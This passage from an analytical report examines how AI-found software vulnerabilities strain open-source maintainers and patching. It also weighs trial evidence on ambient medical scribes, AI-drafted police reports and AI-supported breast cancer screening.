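The fix rate also depends on which total is used. The 217 fixes are 0.6% of all candidates, but maintainers have never seen most of those candidates and could not have fixed them. The 629 patches are 12.4% of the reports that maintainers did receive. Even the higher figure is low, so Garrity is right about the main point, that flaws are being found much faster than they are being fixed.

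Anthropic defines a duplicate as a flaw that matches another of its own findings. The ledger's 1,654 duplicates therefore don't show that other people are finding the flaws while Anthropic waits to report them, although Garrity reads them that way. The 18 published flaws that maintainers patched before Anthropic reported them are better evidence for Garrity's worry.

About 1.4% of all flaws published in 2026 are known to have been used in attacks. At that rate, about six of Anthropic's 442 would have been used, but only two are known to have been. This could mean that the flaws were of little use to attackers, or that defenders fixed them before attackers could use them, which was the purpose of the project.

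The reviewers' 94.2% covers only the 17% of candidates that the firms have examined, and it counts as real both duplicates and flaws that maintainers decline to fix. It also doesn't measure how serious the flaws are. Among the flaws for which Garrity could compare ratings, Claude rated 91.5% high or critical, while the maintainers rated only 51.3% that way. Inflated ratings waste time because they put minor repairs at the head of the queue.

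Both sides have an interest in the matter, since VulnCheck sells data on software flaws and KIberblick runs its own AI scanner, while Anthropic sells the model. In June, the security expert Schneier (2026) complained in *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update* that outsiders had to take the company's word for its results. Anthropic has a good reason to keep the details of unpatched flaws secret. As a partial remedy, it publishes a digital fingerprint of each finding in the ledger, and once it releases the details, anyone can check that they match. A match proves that Anthropic recorded the finding earlier, but not that the flaw is serious.

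### Volunteers who stopped taking reports

Better AI does not necessarily lighten a maintainer's work. A maintainer can quickly throw out a nonsensical bug report, but a convincing one takes hours to check, and if it is correct, the flaw has to be fixed. Open-source maintainers used to receive mostly worthless reports from AI, and according to Anthropic they now get many good ones. By May, several maintainers had told the company that they were badly short of time, and some had asked it to send reports more slowly.

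The maintainers of curl, a widely used tool for transferring data, stopped handling security reports from 1 July to 3 August 2026. In the announcement, *curl summer of bliss* (2026), lead developer Daniel Stenberg gave about four months of heavy pressure as the reason. In a weekly letter of 5 June, he had apologized for leaving proposed changes unreviewed because security reports took up the time.

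The pause gave the maintainers some of that time back. Stenberg's *What the bliss taught us* (2026) describes how they reviewed waiting features, filled gaps in the documentation and went on holiday. Stenberg ignored the one report that arrived by email. No emergency came up, and no company bought a support contract to keep its access to the team. Stenberg expected a rush of saved-up reports in August, and reports had hardly slowed for security teams on other projects that had taken no break.

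Anthropic was only one source of the load. By early November, curl had received 45 of the company's reports. The maintainers had judged 25 of the 34 published ones, rejecting 19 as not being security flaws and rating six as low in severity. Garrity uses this result to question the 94.2%, but also attributes the reports to OSS Scanner, a service Anthropic launched in October that sends participating projects findings no human has reviewed. The curl result therefore applies to unreviewed reports. Anthropic's *OSS Scanner* (2026) warns that the service is meant for projects that can already keep up.

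Since 26 October, curl has accepted reports of low- and medium-severity flaws only in public, according to KIberblick. This spares the maintainers the private correspondence and secrecy of confidential reports. It also lets attackers read about a flaw before a fix exists, a risk the maintainers evidently accept for minor flaws.

The OpenJS Foundation (2026), which supports JavaScript projects such as Node.js, paused its security work from 17 September to 6 October and blamed volunteer burnout from AI-generated reports. Gascón (2026), in *Newsletter #017*, one of the people who do this work, writes that unpaid volunteers do most of the checking and patching in the JavaScript world. The foundation's team published 34 catalogue entries in September, its highest monthly number, although it was closed for almost half the month. By late October it had published 146 in the year, compared with three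 in 2025. (It had only begun to issue them in May 2025.)

No emergency came up during this pause either. Two quiet pauses suggest that most reports can wait a few weeks, but they are weak evidence. Two weeks after the foundation reopened, administrators everywhere had to patch critical flaws at once in PHP and Node.js, which run many websites. The OpenJS Foundation has announced another pause, from 18 December to 4 January, and now treats planned breaks as routine.

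Money could relieve some of the shortage. In September the foundation started an industry-funded programme that pays for security work and supports maintainers. In August Anthropic committed $35 million in credits to open-source security (The Next Web, *Anthropic will give defenders what its strongest model finds*, 2026). Credits buy computing time rather than maintainers' hours, so they help with repairs only as far as AI can write patches that a maintainer can check quickly.

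### Organizations that repair their own code

Results look different when the same organization finds and fixes the flaws. Mozilla tested Mythos Preview on its Firefox browser and found and fixed 271 flaws in version 150, more than ten times as many as it had found in version 148 with the older model Claude Opus 4.6. The internet company Cloudflare found 2,000 bugs in its most important systems, 400 of them of high or critical severity, and its team considered the false alarm rate better than that of human testers.

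Mozilla's developers know the code, so they can quickly tell whether a report is right. They don't need an outside firm to write it up or 90 days of correspondence with people they don't know. Mozilla also pays them to fix the flaws and can move people from other work when the list gets long. A volunteer who gets a report about a weekend project has none of these advantages.

The 271 figure leaves out any flaws that Mozilla had found but not yet fixed, so it is not a success rate. Anthropic has also not published how many hours the repairs took. Mozilla removed more flaws, but doing so may have taken more labour.

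Anthropic's Claude Security, which scans a company's code and suggests fixes, offers a rough comparison. In the first three weeks after its release, business customers used Claude Opus 4.7 to patch more than 2,100 flaws. By the same date, open-source maintainers had patched 97 of the flaws Anthropic had reported. Anthropic attributes the difference largely to companies fixing their own code. The companies' flaws may also have been easier, since Opus 4.7 is worse than Mythos Preview at finding sophisticated ones.

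KIberblick's results with its own scanner suggest that ownership is not the only thing that matters. KIberblick reported 120 flaws to 15 outside projects, or eight per project, which is close to the Glasswing average of 7.5. It says the maintainers have fixed 80% of the flaws, and it credits its practice of checking each finding and sending proof that maintainers can reproduce. Nobody outside KIberblick has checked that figure, and the projects may have been more responsive ones. The practice also takes the finder time on every report, which limits how many reports it can send.

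### When the patches arrive all at once

A company can find and fix flaws in its own software, but its customers still have to install the patches. In November 2026 Microsoft fixed more than 1,200 flaws, nearly 20 times as many as in November 2025, according to a count by the security firm Qualys cited in The Straits Times' *Surge in software patches likely behind recent tech outages, experts say* (2026), a Reuters report. The count does not show how many of them AI found.

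Customers have good reasons both to install a patch quickly and to wait. A skilled reader can tell from a patch what was wrong with the old version, and Google reported in November that attackers were using AI to do this. Every day without the patch is therefore a risk. But patches change the parts of a system that everything else depends on, and an untested one can bring the system down. Yuval Itzchakov of the security company A Security told Reuters that emergency patches now go into core systems within hours, often without full testing.

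The number of fixes matters too. Suppose each fix has a one in 1,000 chance of breaking something at a given company. With 60 fixes in a month, the chance of at least one breakage is about 6%. With 1,200, it is about 70%. The true odds are different because Microsoft packs many fixes into each update and companies test before they install. But if the extra volume shortens the testing, the risk per fix also rises.

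Security teams could skip most patching if they knew in advance which flaws attackers would use, but nobody does. Of roughly 100,000 flaws published in 2026, 1,363 were known by mid-November to have been exploited, according to Josh Bressers of VulnCheck.

Installing an update is not always enough, either. In October, researchers found that anyone could work out the secret keys of eMudhra, a company that issues the certificates computers use to recognize genuine websites. New versions of Node.js stopped trusting eMudhra. But some installations use the operating system's list of trusted issuers, which could still include the company, so Gascón had to write another patch to cover them.

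### The outages of November 2026

Between 11 and 17 November a series of failures hit large American organizations. Grantham-Philips, Chan and Huamani (2026), in *Tech outages are piling up, and AI is raising the stakes*, collected the causes that each had given:

| Date | Organization | Stated cause |
|---|---|---|
| 11 November | Microsoft (email, Teams, Copilot) | A failure during a server upgrade, which it traced to a "latent defect" in a network fix |
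| 13 November | Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) | A malfunction in its network, which stopped flights nationwide for over four hours |
| 16 November | JPMorgan Chase | A software bug that affected internal hardware |
| 16 November | United Airlines | A system outage, with no further cause reported |
| 17 November | Apple | An internal update |
| 17 November | Marriott | A technical issue |
| 17 November | National Security Agency (NSA) | Scheduled routine maintenance |

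The NSA's outage is the only one with an official explanation that involves newly found flaws. Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, told Fox News that patching after the October alert about PHP had left some systems unable to restart, including some at the NSA. AI had helped find the PHP flaws, but the link between them and the outage depends on Clayton's account. The NSA itself described the outage as routine maintenance, which could include patching but does not suggest haste.

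Others made the link in general terms. Secretary of State Marco Rubio said that companies' patching was at times "creating short-term disruption", but he did not name an outage. Anne Neuberger, a former White House security official who now works at the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz, said that companies find ten times as many flaws with AI and that patching on that scale can cause problems. Reuters, citing experts and officials, reported that hurried patching was "likely a major factor", but in the same sentence called the causes unclear. These are informed guesses about a pattern, and several of the people making them sell security services or invest in technology companies.

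The details the companies released only partly support the guesses. Microsoft's outage began with a fix, but the company had started rolling it out in the summer, months before the November rush. It has not said what the fix was for, so outsiders can't tell whether it closed a security hole, or whether AI had found that hole. Apple's update may have had nothing to do with security. A source at one large bank told Reuters that the bank was rushing to install patches, but this was after the banking outage and doesn't show what caused it. No one has publicly tied the FAA's failure to a patch.

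Microsoft denied that "AI / agents" had caused its outage. That denial covers a mistake by an AI system, but not a hurried human response to flaws that AI had found. The government and the companies said there was no evidence that the outages were linked to one another or to a cyberattack. Clayton repeated this to Congress on 18 November, a day after blaming patching for the NSA's trouble. The two statements do not conflict, because separate organizations can have trouble with the same kind of work without one failure causing another.

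John Cosgrove, who runs the consultancy Walden Advisory, gave Reuters a different explanation for the banks' problems. He said they had used AI mainly to cut costs in the short term and let their systems fall behind, and that AI is now forcing changes on them faster than they can manage. He gave no evidence about any particular bank. Testing his explanation would require incident reports showing when and why each change was made and how it was tested, and none of the organizations has published one.

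## Drafting medical notes and police reports

Unlike software maintainers, who can refuse bug reports they have no time to check, doctors and police officers must complete their records and sign them, even when AI wrote the first draft. Ambient scribes listen to a consultation and draft the doctor's note. Draft One, made by the police equipment company Axon, turns the audio from an officer's body camera into a draft report. Both are sold as ways to save writing time, but a person still has to read and correct the draft before signing it.

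### Three randomized trials of ambient scribes

American doctors spend an average of 2.3 hours on documentation for every eight hours of patient care, according to *Changes in Clinician Time Expenditure and Visit Quantity* (Rotenstein, Holmgren and colleagues). Microsoft has advertised that its scribe, DAX Copilot, saves five minutes per consultation, but *Quantifying the Expectation-Realisation Gap for Agentic AI Systems* (Lobentanzer, 2026) cites measured savings of less than a minute per note.

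In *Ambient AI Scribes in Clinical Practice*, Lukac, Turner and colleagues (2025) randomly assigned 238 physicians at the University of California, Los Angeles (UCLA) to use DAX, a rival product called Nabla, or no scribe for two months. Nabla users' average time writing a note fell by 41 seconds, from 4 minutes 30 seconds to 3 minutes 49 seconds, according to UCLA Health's *UCLA study finds AI scribes may reduce documentation time*. But doctors without a scribe also got 18 seconds faster, so Nabla itself saved about 23 seconds. DAX saved about 5 seconds, which could easily be chance. Since doctors took less than five minutes to write a note before the trial, Microsoft's figure must include time spent on something other than writing.

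Doctors used Nabla in only 29.5% of visits. If the whole average saving of 23 seconds per visit came from those visits, the tool saved about 78 seconds in each. *Ambient AI Scribes and Emergency Department Documentation Burden*, an observational study, found a similar saving of 72.6 seconds per patient. At that rate, a doctor who used the scribe for all 20 patients in a shift would save about 24 minutes.

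At the University of Wisconsin, 66 practitioners were randomly assigned to start using the scribe Abridge in one of three waves. *A Pragmatic Randomized Controlled Trial of Ambient Artificial Intelligence* (Afshar and Baumann, 2026) reports that the scribe saved about 20 minutes a day. This is the largest saving in the three trials, partly because the typical participant used the scribe for 71% of notes. All the participants had volunteered, and 79% were women, a group that saved about twice as much documentation time as men in the study by Rotenstein and colleagues.

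The third trial compared two scribes. In *Comparing ambient scribes* (Chowdhury, Casey and colleagues, 2026), 160 clinicians at Duke University used both in random order. No group worked without a scribe, so the trial does not measure how much time a scribe saves.

| | UCLA | Wisconsin | Duke |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clinicians | 238 | 66 | 160 |
| Products | DAX and Nabla, against no scribe | Abridge, against no scribe | Two unnamed scribes, against each other |
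| Time on notes | Nabla: 23 seconds less per note; DAX: no significant change | 20 minutes less per day | 3.2 minutes a day less with one product than with the other |
| After-hours work | Not a listed outcome | 11 minutes less per day, not significant | Largely unaffected |
| Burnout | Scores about 7% better with either product | Share with high work exhaustion fell from 56.1% to 35.4% | Personal and work burnout fell with both |
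| Errors | Doctors "occasionally" noticed clinically significant ones; one mild safety event | An AI grader scored accuracy 4.44 out of 5 | Not a listed outcome |

The Wisconsin time figures exclude a few extreme values that arose when the researchers scaled the logs to an eight-hour day. With those values included, the fall in after-hours work looked significant. None of the three trials was designed to show whether clinicians saw more patients.

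### What the health systems announced

The University of Wisconsin's health system announced that ambient AI notetaking saved each provider 30 minutes a day, according to Healthcare Purchasing News' *Trial Finds Ambient AI Notetaking Reduces Healthcare Practitioner Burnout*. That is 50% more than its own trial found. *Ambient AI cut chart closure time up to 39% at Jefferson Health* (Bruce, 2026) reports that clinicians at the Philadelphia system also cut their after-hours work by up to 16.6%. Both "up to" figures are best results, not averages. Chart closure time also measures how soon a clinician finishes a note, not how long they work on it, so a doctor who signs a note at noon instead of eight in the evening closes the chart eight hours sooner even if the writing took just as long.

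Many announcements compare the same clinicians before and after they got a scribe, with no comparison group. The review *Real-World Evidence Synthesis of Digital Scribes* describes a group of 3,442 physicians in which scribe users went from 5.3 to 4.8 minutes per note, while their colleagues without a scribe went from 5.0 to 4.7. A before-and-after comparison would show a saving of 30 seconds per note, but subtracting the colleagues' improvement leaves 12 seconds.

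Simulations can mislead too. In *Evaluating the impact of artificial intelligence scribes on clinical documentation*, primary care providers saw simulated patients, and documentation fell from 36.3% of the visit to 11.2%, but the visits did not get significantly shorter. Doctors' impressions are no more reliable. In a study of 252 physicians that Lobentanzer cites, 86.5% thought they had become faster, but they had saved no more time than the rest.

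### Why the saved minutes rarely become visits

The largest study of scribes outside a trial, published by Rotenstein and colleagues in April 2026, followed 8,581 clinicians at five American academic centres, 1,809 of whom got a scribe. Compared with the others, clinicians with a scribe spent 16 fewer minutes on documentation for every eight hours of scheduled patient care, a cut of about 10%. Their total time in the electronic record fell by only 13 minutes, so some of the time moved to other work in the record, which Rotenstein and colleagues suggest may have been checking notes, answering patients' messages or reading test results. Work outside scheduled hours did not change significantly.

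The clinicians with a scribe saw about half a patient more per week, or 1.7%. Sixteen minutes in eight hours is 3.3% of the schedule, so filling all of that time with visits would have let them see at most about 3.3% more patients. By this rough measure, about half of the freed time became visits. But the plausible range for the extra visits is 0.6% to 2.9%, so the true share could be anywhere from a fifth to nearly all. Most of the clinicians had also chosen to get a scribe, and may already have been planning to see more patients.

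The time an AI scribe saves on notes is hard to turn into another visit. In *Impact of an Ambient AI Scribe Among Clinicians and Patients* (Tan and Heng, 2026), observers timed nine clinicians in Singapore over 169 consultations. Documentation took 4.5 minutes per patient with the scribe and 5.3 without it, but the total time per patient, about 13 minutes, did not change significantly. Even if all 48 seconds had come off the total, a clinician would have had to see 16 or 17 patients, which takes about three and a half hours, to save enough time for one more appointment. Patients would also have had to arrive before their scheduled times, because clinics book fixed-length appointments days or weeks ahead.

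*Ambient scribe in general practice*, a study in which outside observers timed family doctors, found the same pattern. Doctors spent 42.7 fewer seconds on documentation per consultation, but consultations took as long as before. The doctors had to review every summary because the scribe was not always accurate and often missed what patients expressed without words.

Reading a draft is quicker than typing one, but the doctor still has to decide what matters. The general practice notes also became longer with the scribe, so every colleague who later opens one has more to read. *AI scribe use associated with reduced documentation time but longer clinical notes* (Wong, 2026) summarizes another study that found longer notes.

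In Wisconsin, the money came from replacing a paid service. Before the trial, the health system had paid for virtual scribes, who take notes remotely, for 250 of its clinicians. By January 2026 only 35 still used one, and the yearly cost had fallen by $4.4 million, or about $20,000 for each clinician who gave up the service. Rotenstein and colleagues estimated that the extra visits in their study, where AI freed a few minutes of a doctor's day, brought in $167 a month per clinician. That is about $2,000 a year, a tenth of the Wisconsin savings per clinician.

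### Less exhaustion

Clinicians in all three trials reported less burnout, although their notes took only a little less time. The drop in burnout seems to come mostly from how the work feels. In interviews after the trial, ten of the Wisconsin participants described less mental strain and more attention to the patient. Nearly all said they would be disappointed, or would consider leaving, if the health system took the scribe away.

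In Singapore, clinicians with a scribe looked at the patient for 77% of the consultation, compared with 70% without one, and 27 of 39 surveyed patients agreed that their doctor had focused on them more. But in the general practice study, neither patients nor doctors thought communication had improved.

The burnout results call for some caution because clinicians knew whether they had a scribe, and people who volunteered to try one may rate their work more favourably once they have it. Lukac and colleagues call their burnout findings provisional until larger trials confirm them. Still, the results point in the same direction across three places and several products, and keeping a doctor is very valuable to a hospital even if that doctor sees no more patients than before.

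In a commentary published alongside the study by Rotenstein and colleagues, researchers at the health insurer Kaiser Permanente warned health systems against filling the freed time with more visits. They argued that doing so would waste a benefit that could have gone toward better care, according to The Medical Republic's *Not much time saved by AI scribes, large study finds*. A manager who pays for scribes by adding appointments may well bring the exhaustion back.

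### The trial of Draft One

When Axon launched Draft One in April 2024, it said that police agencies testing the tool had saved about an hour of paperwork per officer per day, according to Police Magazine's *Axon Introduces AI-Powered, Automated Police Reporting Tool* (2024). The company also advertises a testimonial from the police in Fort Collins, Colorado, who said the tool had cut report-writing time by 82%. Its chief executive, Rick Smith, told investors that at least half of a police department's workload could be automated, as Proof News' *Can AI Replace Cops' Work?* reports, but a sergeant in Arizona called that absurd.

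Even if eight officers each save an hour on reports, the department does not gain an extra eight-hour shift. The saved time is scattered between calls, so it does not give the department a ninth officer to send to an emergency.

*No man's hand* (Adams, Barter and colleagues, 2024), the first experiment to test the claim, found that officers with Draft One did not write their reports faster than officers without it. The randomized trial, whose analysis plan was published in advance, included 85 officers in the patrol division of a medium-sized American police department. In a survey afterwards, 48% of the officers who had used the tool said it saved them time.

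AI seems to have shifted officers' effort from typing to checking. Associated Press (2024) described an Oklahoma City sergeant who would normally have spent 30 to 45 minutes writing up an hour-long search with a police dog. AI can draft such a report in seconds, but the officer has to read and correct it and add whatever the microphone did not pick up. Police in Anchorage, Alaska, tried the AI tool Draft One for three months and gave it up. The deputy chief said reviewing the drafts had cut into the time saved, according to the digital rights group EFF. Police in Manchester, New Hampshire, the first agency to test the tool, also dropped it in 2024, Techdirt reports.

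Later evidence on other police tools is also unfavorable. In a summary quoted by the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU), Ian Adams, the criminologist who led the Draft One trial, cites a 2025 study by Walley and Glasspoole-Bird in which a different AI tool added 18.5 minutes per incident. Adams also says that no independent evaluation supports the claims vendors make to police departments. Axon's newer Form One only has to put names and addresses into the right boxes of a form. Techdirt's *Axon Insists Its AI Makes Police Reports Easier* (2026) reports that an officer in an Indiana town wrote to a colleague that, because of errors, a form that used to take 30 seconds by hand now took three minutes.

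The Draft One trial is more than two years old, and the models behind such tools have improved greatly since. A better draft needs fewer corrections, but the officer still has to read all of it.

Draft One could pay for itself by saving far less than the advertised hour a day. East Palo Alto, California, pays about $70 per camera per month, or $840 a year, according to the broadcaster KQED. If an officer's time costs the city $60 an hour, the tool breaks even at 14 hours a year, or about 16 minutes a week. A trial as small as the one by Adams and colleagues might miss a saving of that size. A police chief who buys the tool for that saving takes a much smaller risk than one who leaves posts unfilled because of the advertised hour. East Palo Alto's chief, who was eight officers short of a budgeted 36, did not expect the tool to solve the shortage.

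### What the signature covers

A police report is often the only official account of an incident. *Generative Suspicion and the Risks of AI-Assisted Police Reports* (Ferguson, 2025) explains that these reports can influence whether a judge finds grounds for an arrest or keeps a suspect in jail, and whether the suspect accepts a plea bargain. A medical note guides the next doctor's treatment. The signature on either document means that someone who was there vouches for it.

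The signer is in one way the ideal checker, since nobody else knows what the patient said or what the officer saw, but has to check the draft from memory. This makes omissions much harder to notice than wrong statements. A doctor can see a wrong drug name in the note, but can notice a missing allergy only by recalling the conversation without help from the text. In four earlier audits of AI notes, omissions made up 54% to 86% of the errors. Reading the draft may also change the signer's memory of the event, which is one of the ACLU's objections to AI police reports.

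Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026), in *One note in three*, ran the same 142 consultations through three commercial AI scribes and collected 565 unsigned notes. AI models proposed errors, and two further checks by AI models rejected any where the note's wording was reasonably defensible. In 31.3% of the notes, at least one error passed both checks. Some notes of telephone calls described a physical examination. In one consultation the clinician retracted a treatment aloud, but two of the products recorded it as given.

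The rate depends heavily on how strictly the checkers judge. When Fox and colleagues told the same model to be lenient, it confirmed 79.0% of possible errors instead of 9.3%. The share of sampled notes containing an error ranged from 28% to 97%, depending on the standard. The strict count is probably not exaggerated, because a physician on the team upheld 20 of 21 errors that had passed the strict check, and an outside clinician upheld 12 of 12. The scribes had no access to patients' records. Many hospitals would give them that access, and it would have prevented some of the errors, such as invented names. Excluding invented names and dates, the rate is 24.8%.

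Doctors also make mistakes in their own notes. A comparison by a scribe vendor's staff found invented content in 31% of AI notes and 20% of physicians' notes. In a study in *Annals of Internal Medicine*, notes by 18 clinicians scored better than notes by 11 AI scribes on every measure, according to MDLinx's *AI scribes hit the 'modest savings' chapter*. But the clinicians worked from recordings of standard visits, not at the end of a long clinic.

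These figures all describe uncorrected drafts. There is much less evidence on the errors that remain after a professional has signed the document, and the best of it comes from police reports. Adams and colleagues later showed 80 reports from a randomized trial to 92 senior officers who normally approve reports. Officers had written 20 of the reports with Draft One. The reviewers could not tell which ones AI had drafted. They rated the AI-drafted reports significantly less accurate, by enough to move a typical report from the 50th percentile to the 36th, but approved them just as often as the others.

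The reviewers had not witnessed the incidents, so they could judge only how accurate a report seemed. Accuracy was also one of five qualities they rated, and if the five were unrelated, a difference this large would appear by chance on at least one of them about one time in six. The approval rates are more worrying. If the AI reports really were less accurate, neither the officers who signed them nor experienced supervisors kept the errors out of the record.

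Comparing drafts with signed versions would show what people change and what they leave. Some hospitals keep both. *Understanding Stigmatizing Language in Clinical Documentation* (2026) uses 98,331 passages from the University of California, Irvine, each stored as the AI wrote it and as the clinician signed it. *Evaluation of an AI Medical Scribe After 236,153 Notes Generated* (Sanmark, Vartiainen and colleagues, 2026) analyses how 1,295 clinicians in a European health system edited their drafts. Some of the researchers work for the scribe's maker. Such data can show that a doctor changed nothing, but someone still has to listen to the recording to know whether the draft was right.

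Draft One does not keep the drafts it writes, EFF reported in July 2025. The officer confirms having reviewed the draft and copies the text into the report, and the draft disappears when the officer closes the window. A defence lawyer who wants to know which sentences the officer wrote has to rely on the officer's word. The officer's signature doesn't show how long the officer spent reviewing the draft.

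## Breast cancer screening, where the workload did fall

In much of Europe, two radiologists read each woman's breast screening images. A Swedish trial used AI to decide when one was enough, and the radiologists did 44% fewer readings and found more cancers. The workload fell because the programme could drop some second readings altogether, whereas a doctor who uses an AI scribe or a police officer who signs an AI-written report still has to read every draft.

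### One reader or two

Screening programmes regularly invite healthy women for a mammogram, an X-ray of the breast. European guidelines recommend double reading, in which two radiologists examine the images and a consensus meeting settles doubtful cases. The second reader catches some cancers the first one misses, but nearly all the images are normal, so most second readings only confirm a normal result. *Viewpoint on the Consequences and Mitigation of Cognitive Bias* reports that a shortage of experienced breast radiologists makes double reading hard to sustain in several countries.

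The Swedish trial, known as MASAI, ran at four sites from April 2021 to December 2022. Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues (2025), in *Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer detected in the Mammography Screening*, describe how a computer randomly assigned 105,934 women to standard double reading or to reading with AI. In the AI group, a program called Transpara gave each examination a risk score from 1 to 10. Its makers had calibrated it so that about a tenth of examinations would get each score, and the score determined who read the images:

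| Risk score | Share of examinations | Who read them |
|---|---|---|
| 1 to 7 | about 70% | One radiologist |
| 8 or 9 | about 20% | One radiologist, with AI marks on suspicious areas |
| 10 | about 10% | Two radiologists, with AI marks |
| Highest 1% (part of score 10) | about 1% | Two radiologists, told to recall the woman for more tests unless the finding was obviously a false alarm |

The sixteen radiologists could see the score from the start but were told to finish their own reading before turning on the marks. Before each session they rolled a die to decide which group's images to read, so differences in skill between readers could not favour one group.

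The rule determined the size of the saving. With two readings for a tenth of the women and one for everyone else, each woman needs 1.1 readings on average instead of 2, a cut of 45%. The trial measured 44.2%. It was needed mainly to find out whether a single reader would miss more cancers.

| | With AI | Double reading |
|---|---|---|
| Women analysed | 53,043 | 52,872 |
| Readings | 61,248 | 109,692 |
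| Women recalled | 1,110 | 1,027 |
| Cancers found | 338 | 262 |
| Recalled women without cancer | 772 | 765 |
| Cancers found per 1,000 women | 6.4 | 5.0 |

Radiologists with AI found 29% more cancers (plausible range 9% to 51%). They recalled 83 more women, and 76 more of the recalled women had cancer, so there were only seven more false alarms.

Readers probably found more cancers because of the AI's marks and scores, and because they were instructed to recall women whose scores were in the highest 1%. Reducing the number of readings is very unlikely to have increased detection by itself, although readers may have been less tired, which could have helped a little.

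Kristina Lång, who leads the trial, also credits practice, telling Lundagård (2025) that the radiologists had learned to work better with the software. The lead in detection was about 20% after the first 80,033 women, according to *Augmentation or erosion*, and later rose to 29% although the software had not changed. The rise could also be due to chance. The interim rates imply that among the last 26,000 or so women, radiologists found about 94 cancers with AI and 58 without, and the difference between counts this small can easily vary.

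### Cancers that surfaced between screenings

Interval cancers are those found after a normal screening and before the next one, usually because a woman notices symptoms. They tend to be aggressive, and their number shows how much a screening programme misses. The trial's main purpose was to show that AI would not raise their rate by more than 20%.

Gommers, Hernström and colleagues (2026), in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening*, counted 1.55 interval cancers per 1,000 women with AI and 1.76 with double reading. That is 12% fewer, but the true effect could plausibly be from 35% fewer to 18% more. The trial therefore narrowly met its target but did not establish that AI prevents interval cancers.

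Sensitivity, the share of all cancers that screening caught, was 80.5% with AI and 73.8% without. (Other fields call this recall, but in screening, recall means inviting a woman back.) The published rates work out to about 82 interval cancers, those that surfaced in the two years after screening, in the AI group and 93 in the other. So with AI, radiologists found 76 more cancers at screening, but only about 11 fewer surfaced in the next two years. Most of the extra cancers would probably not have surfaced in that time. Some would have been found at a later screening, when treatment might have been harder. Others might never have caused harm, and those women would have been treated without benefit.

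Hernström and colleagues give reasons to think that many of the extra cancers mattered. Most were small invasive tumours that had not reached the lymph nodes, the kind screening is meant to find. Another 23 were in situ cancers, which have not spread into surrounding tissue. About half of these 23 were of the highest grade, and there was no increase in the lowest grade. Results from later screening rounds are needed to determine how many of the women benefited.

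### Routine use in Germany and a test in England

Results from four sites in one country may not hold elsewhere. *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening* describes PRAIM, a study of ordinary practice in Germany's national screening programme. It covered 463,094 women and 119 radiologists, who could choose whether to use AI. With AI, they found 6.7 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 5.7 without it, and recalled 37.4 women per 1,000 instead of 38.3. German radiologists recall women at nearly twice the rate of those in the Swedish trial, so the improvement in detection does not seem to depend on one country's habits.

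Because the radiologists chose when to use the tool, the comparison is weaker than a randomized one. Radiologists who like AI may differ from those who don't, and the same radiologist may use it for particular kinds of images. PRAIM supports the claim that AI helps radiologists find cancers, but because Germany requires two readers, it did not test what happens when a programme drops the second reader.

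The number of readings removed is a poor measure of the time saved. *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening*, a study of Google's mammography system in English screening, reports a simulation on past images in which AI replaced the second reader entirely. The number of readings fell by half, but reading time fell by only 32%, presumably because people still had to settle disagreements between the radiologist and the AI.

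The same project then ran the system at 12 sites without letting it influence care. Its scores were distributed differently on the new images than on the old ones, and the alarm threshold needed adjusting. A similar shift in scores would undermine the Swedish rule. If the software began to give a score of 10 to a fifth of women, the saving would drop from 45% to 40%. If it scored too low, the saving would increase, but more cancers would go to a single reader. All the images in the Swedish trial came from one make of machine, so a programme with mixed equipment would have to check the scores first.

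### Why the saving held

The Swedish programme saved reading time and added almost no time for checking the AI's work, because the remaining radiologist would have read the images anyway. The saving also did not depend on each radiologist working faster or finding a use for spare minutes, because the second reading never reached the work list. Automatically closing security alerts removes work in a similar way, but in the Swedish trial a person still looked at every image.

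The workload also fell because the software removed an entire reader. Adding AI to an unchanged process can bring better results and more work. *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening* describes a trial, ScreenTrustCAD, in which researchers added AI as a third reader alongside two radiologists. Any image above a set risk score went to the consensus meeting, even if neither radiologist had flagged it. Triple reading performed better than conventional reading, but people had more cases to discuss.

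Screening suits this kind of rule because radiologists answer the same question thousands of times. Eleven of the 16 Swedish readers examined images from more than 5,000 women a year. That volume made it possible to calibrate the scores and run a trial large enough to detect changes in a rare outcome. Mistakes in screening are also unusually easy to find, because a biopsy shows whether a recalled woman has cancer and the cancer registry records women who are diagnosed later.

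The researchers used this feedback before anyone permanently changed the service. They first ran tests on old images, then checked safety after 80,000 women had enrolled, and later reported detection and interval cancers for everyone in the trial. Lund University, where Lång works, says the trial's results have already contributed to several Swedish regions adopting AI support.

### What the trial did not count

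Hernström and colleagues counted readings but did not time them. The eliminated readings were of images scored 1 to 9, which are probably quicker than average to read, so the time saved may well be less than 44%.

If each reading takes one minute, the 48,444 fewer readings saved about 800 hours over 20 months, less than a third of one full-time job. If each of the 83 extra recalls took two hours of staff time, they would use up about a fifth of that saving. The true times could be quite different, but cutting one task by nearly half clearly reduces a department's total work by much less than that.

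The published results also leave out the cost of the software, its installation and its upkeep, and they do not show what radiologists did with the time they saved. In a news release quoted by AJMC (2026), Jessie Gommers said radiologists could turn to other clinical tasks, which might shorten waits for patients. That is plausible where radiologists are scarce, but it has not been measured.

### Advice to a radiologist who still reads every scan

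Many medical AI tools instead show radiologists a prediction but leave the reading to them. Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2026), in *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*, tested this arrangement on chest X-rays with 227 radiologists, most of them from companies that read scans remotely for American hospitals.

Each radiologist judged cases under four conditions, seeing the X-ray alone, with the AI's predictions, with the patient's clinical history, or with both. For each disease, they gave a probability and said whether the patient needed treatment or follow-up. The researchers compared their answers with the averaged opinion of five experienced chest specialists, since many chest conditions have no definitive test.

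The AI alone was more accurate than 78% of the radiologists, but its advice did not improve their accuracy on average, and they took 4% longer with it. The clinical history, which the AI did not have, brought their answers 4% closer to the experts' view.

The radiologists used the AI's advice, moving their estimates about 18% closer to its predictions. The advice helped when the AI was confident that a disease was absent, but hurt when its prediction was intermediate. It also hurt radiologists who had been sure, usually correctly, that nothing was wrong, and these harms cancelled out the benefit.

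Agarwal and colleagues traced the problem to two mistakes in weighing evidence. They fitted a formula of this kind:

**log odds the radiologist reports = b × evidence from the AI + d × log odds from the radiologist's own reading**

A person who combined the evidence perfectly would have b and d both equal to 1, and would count only the information the AI adds to their own reading. The radiologists gave the AI's prediction too little weight, with b smaller than d. They also treated it as independent evidence, although it was based on the same X-ray.

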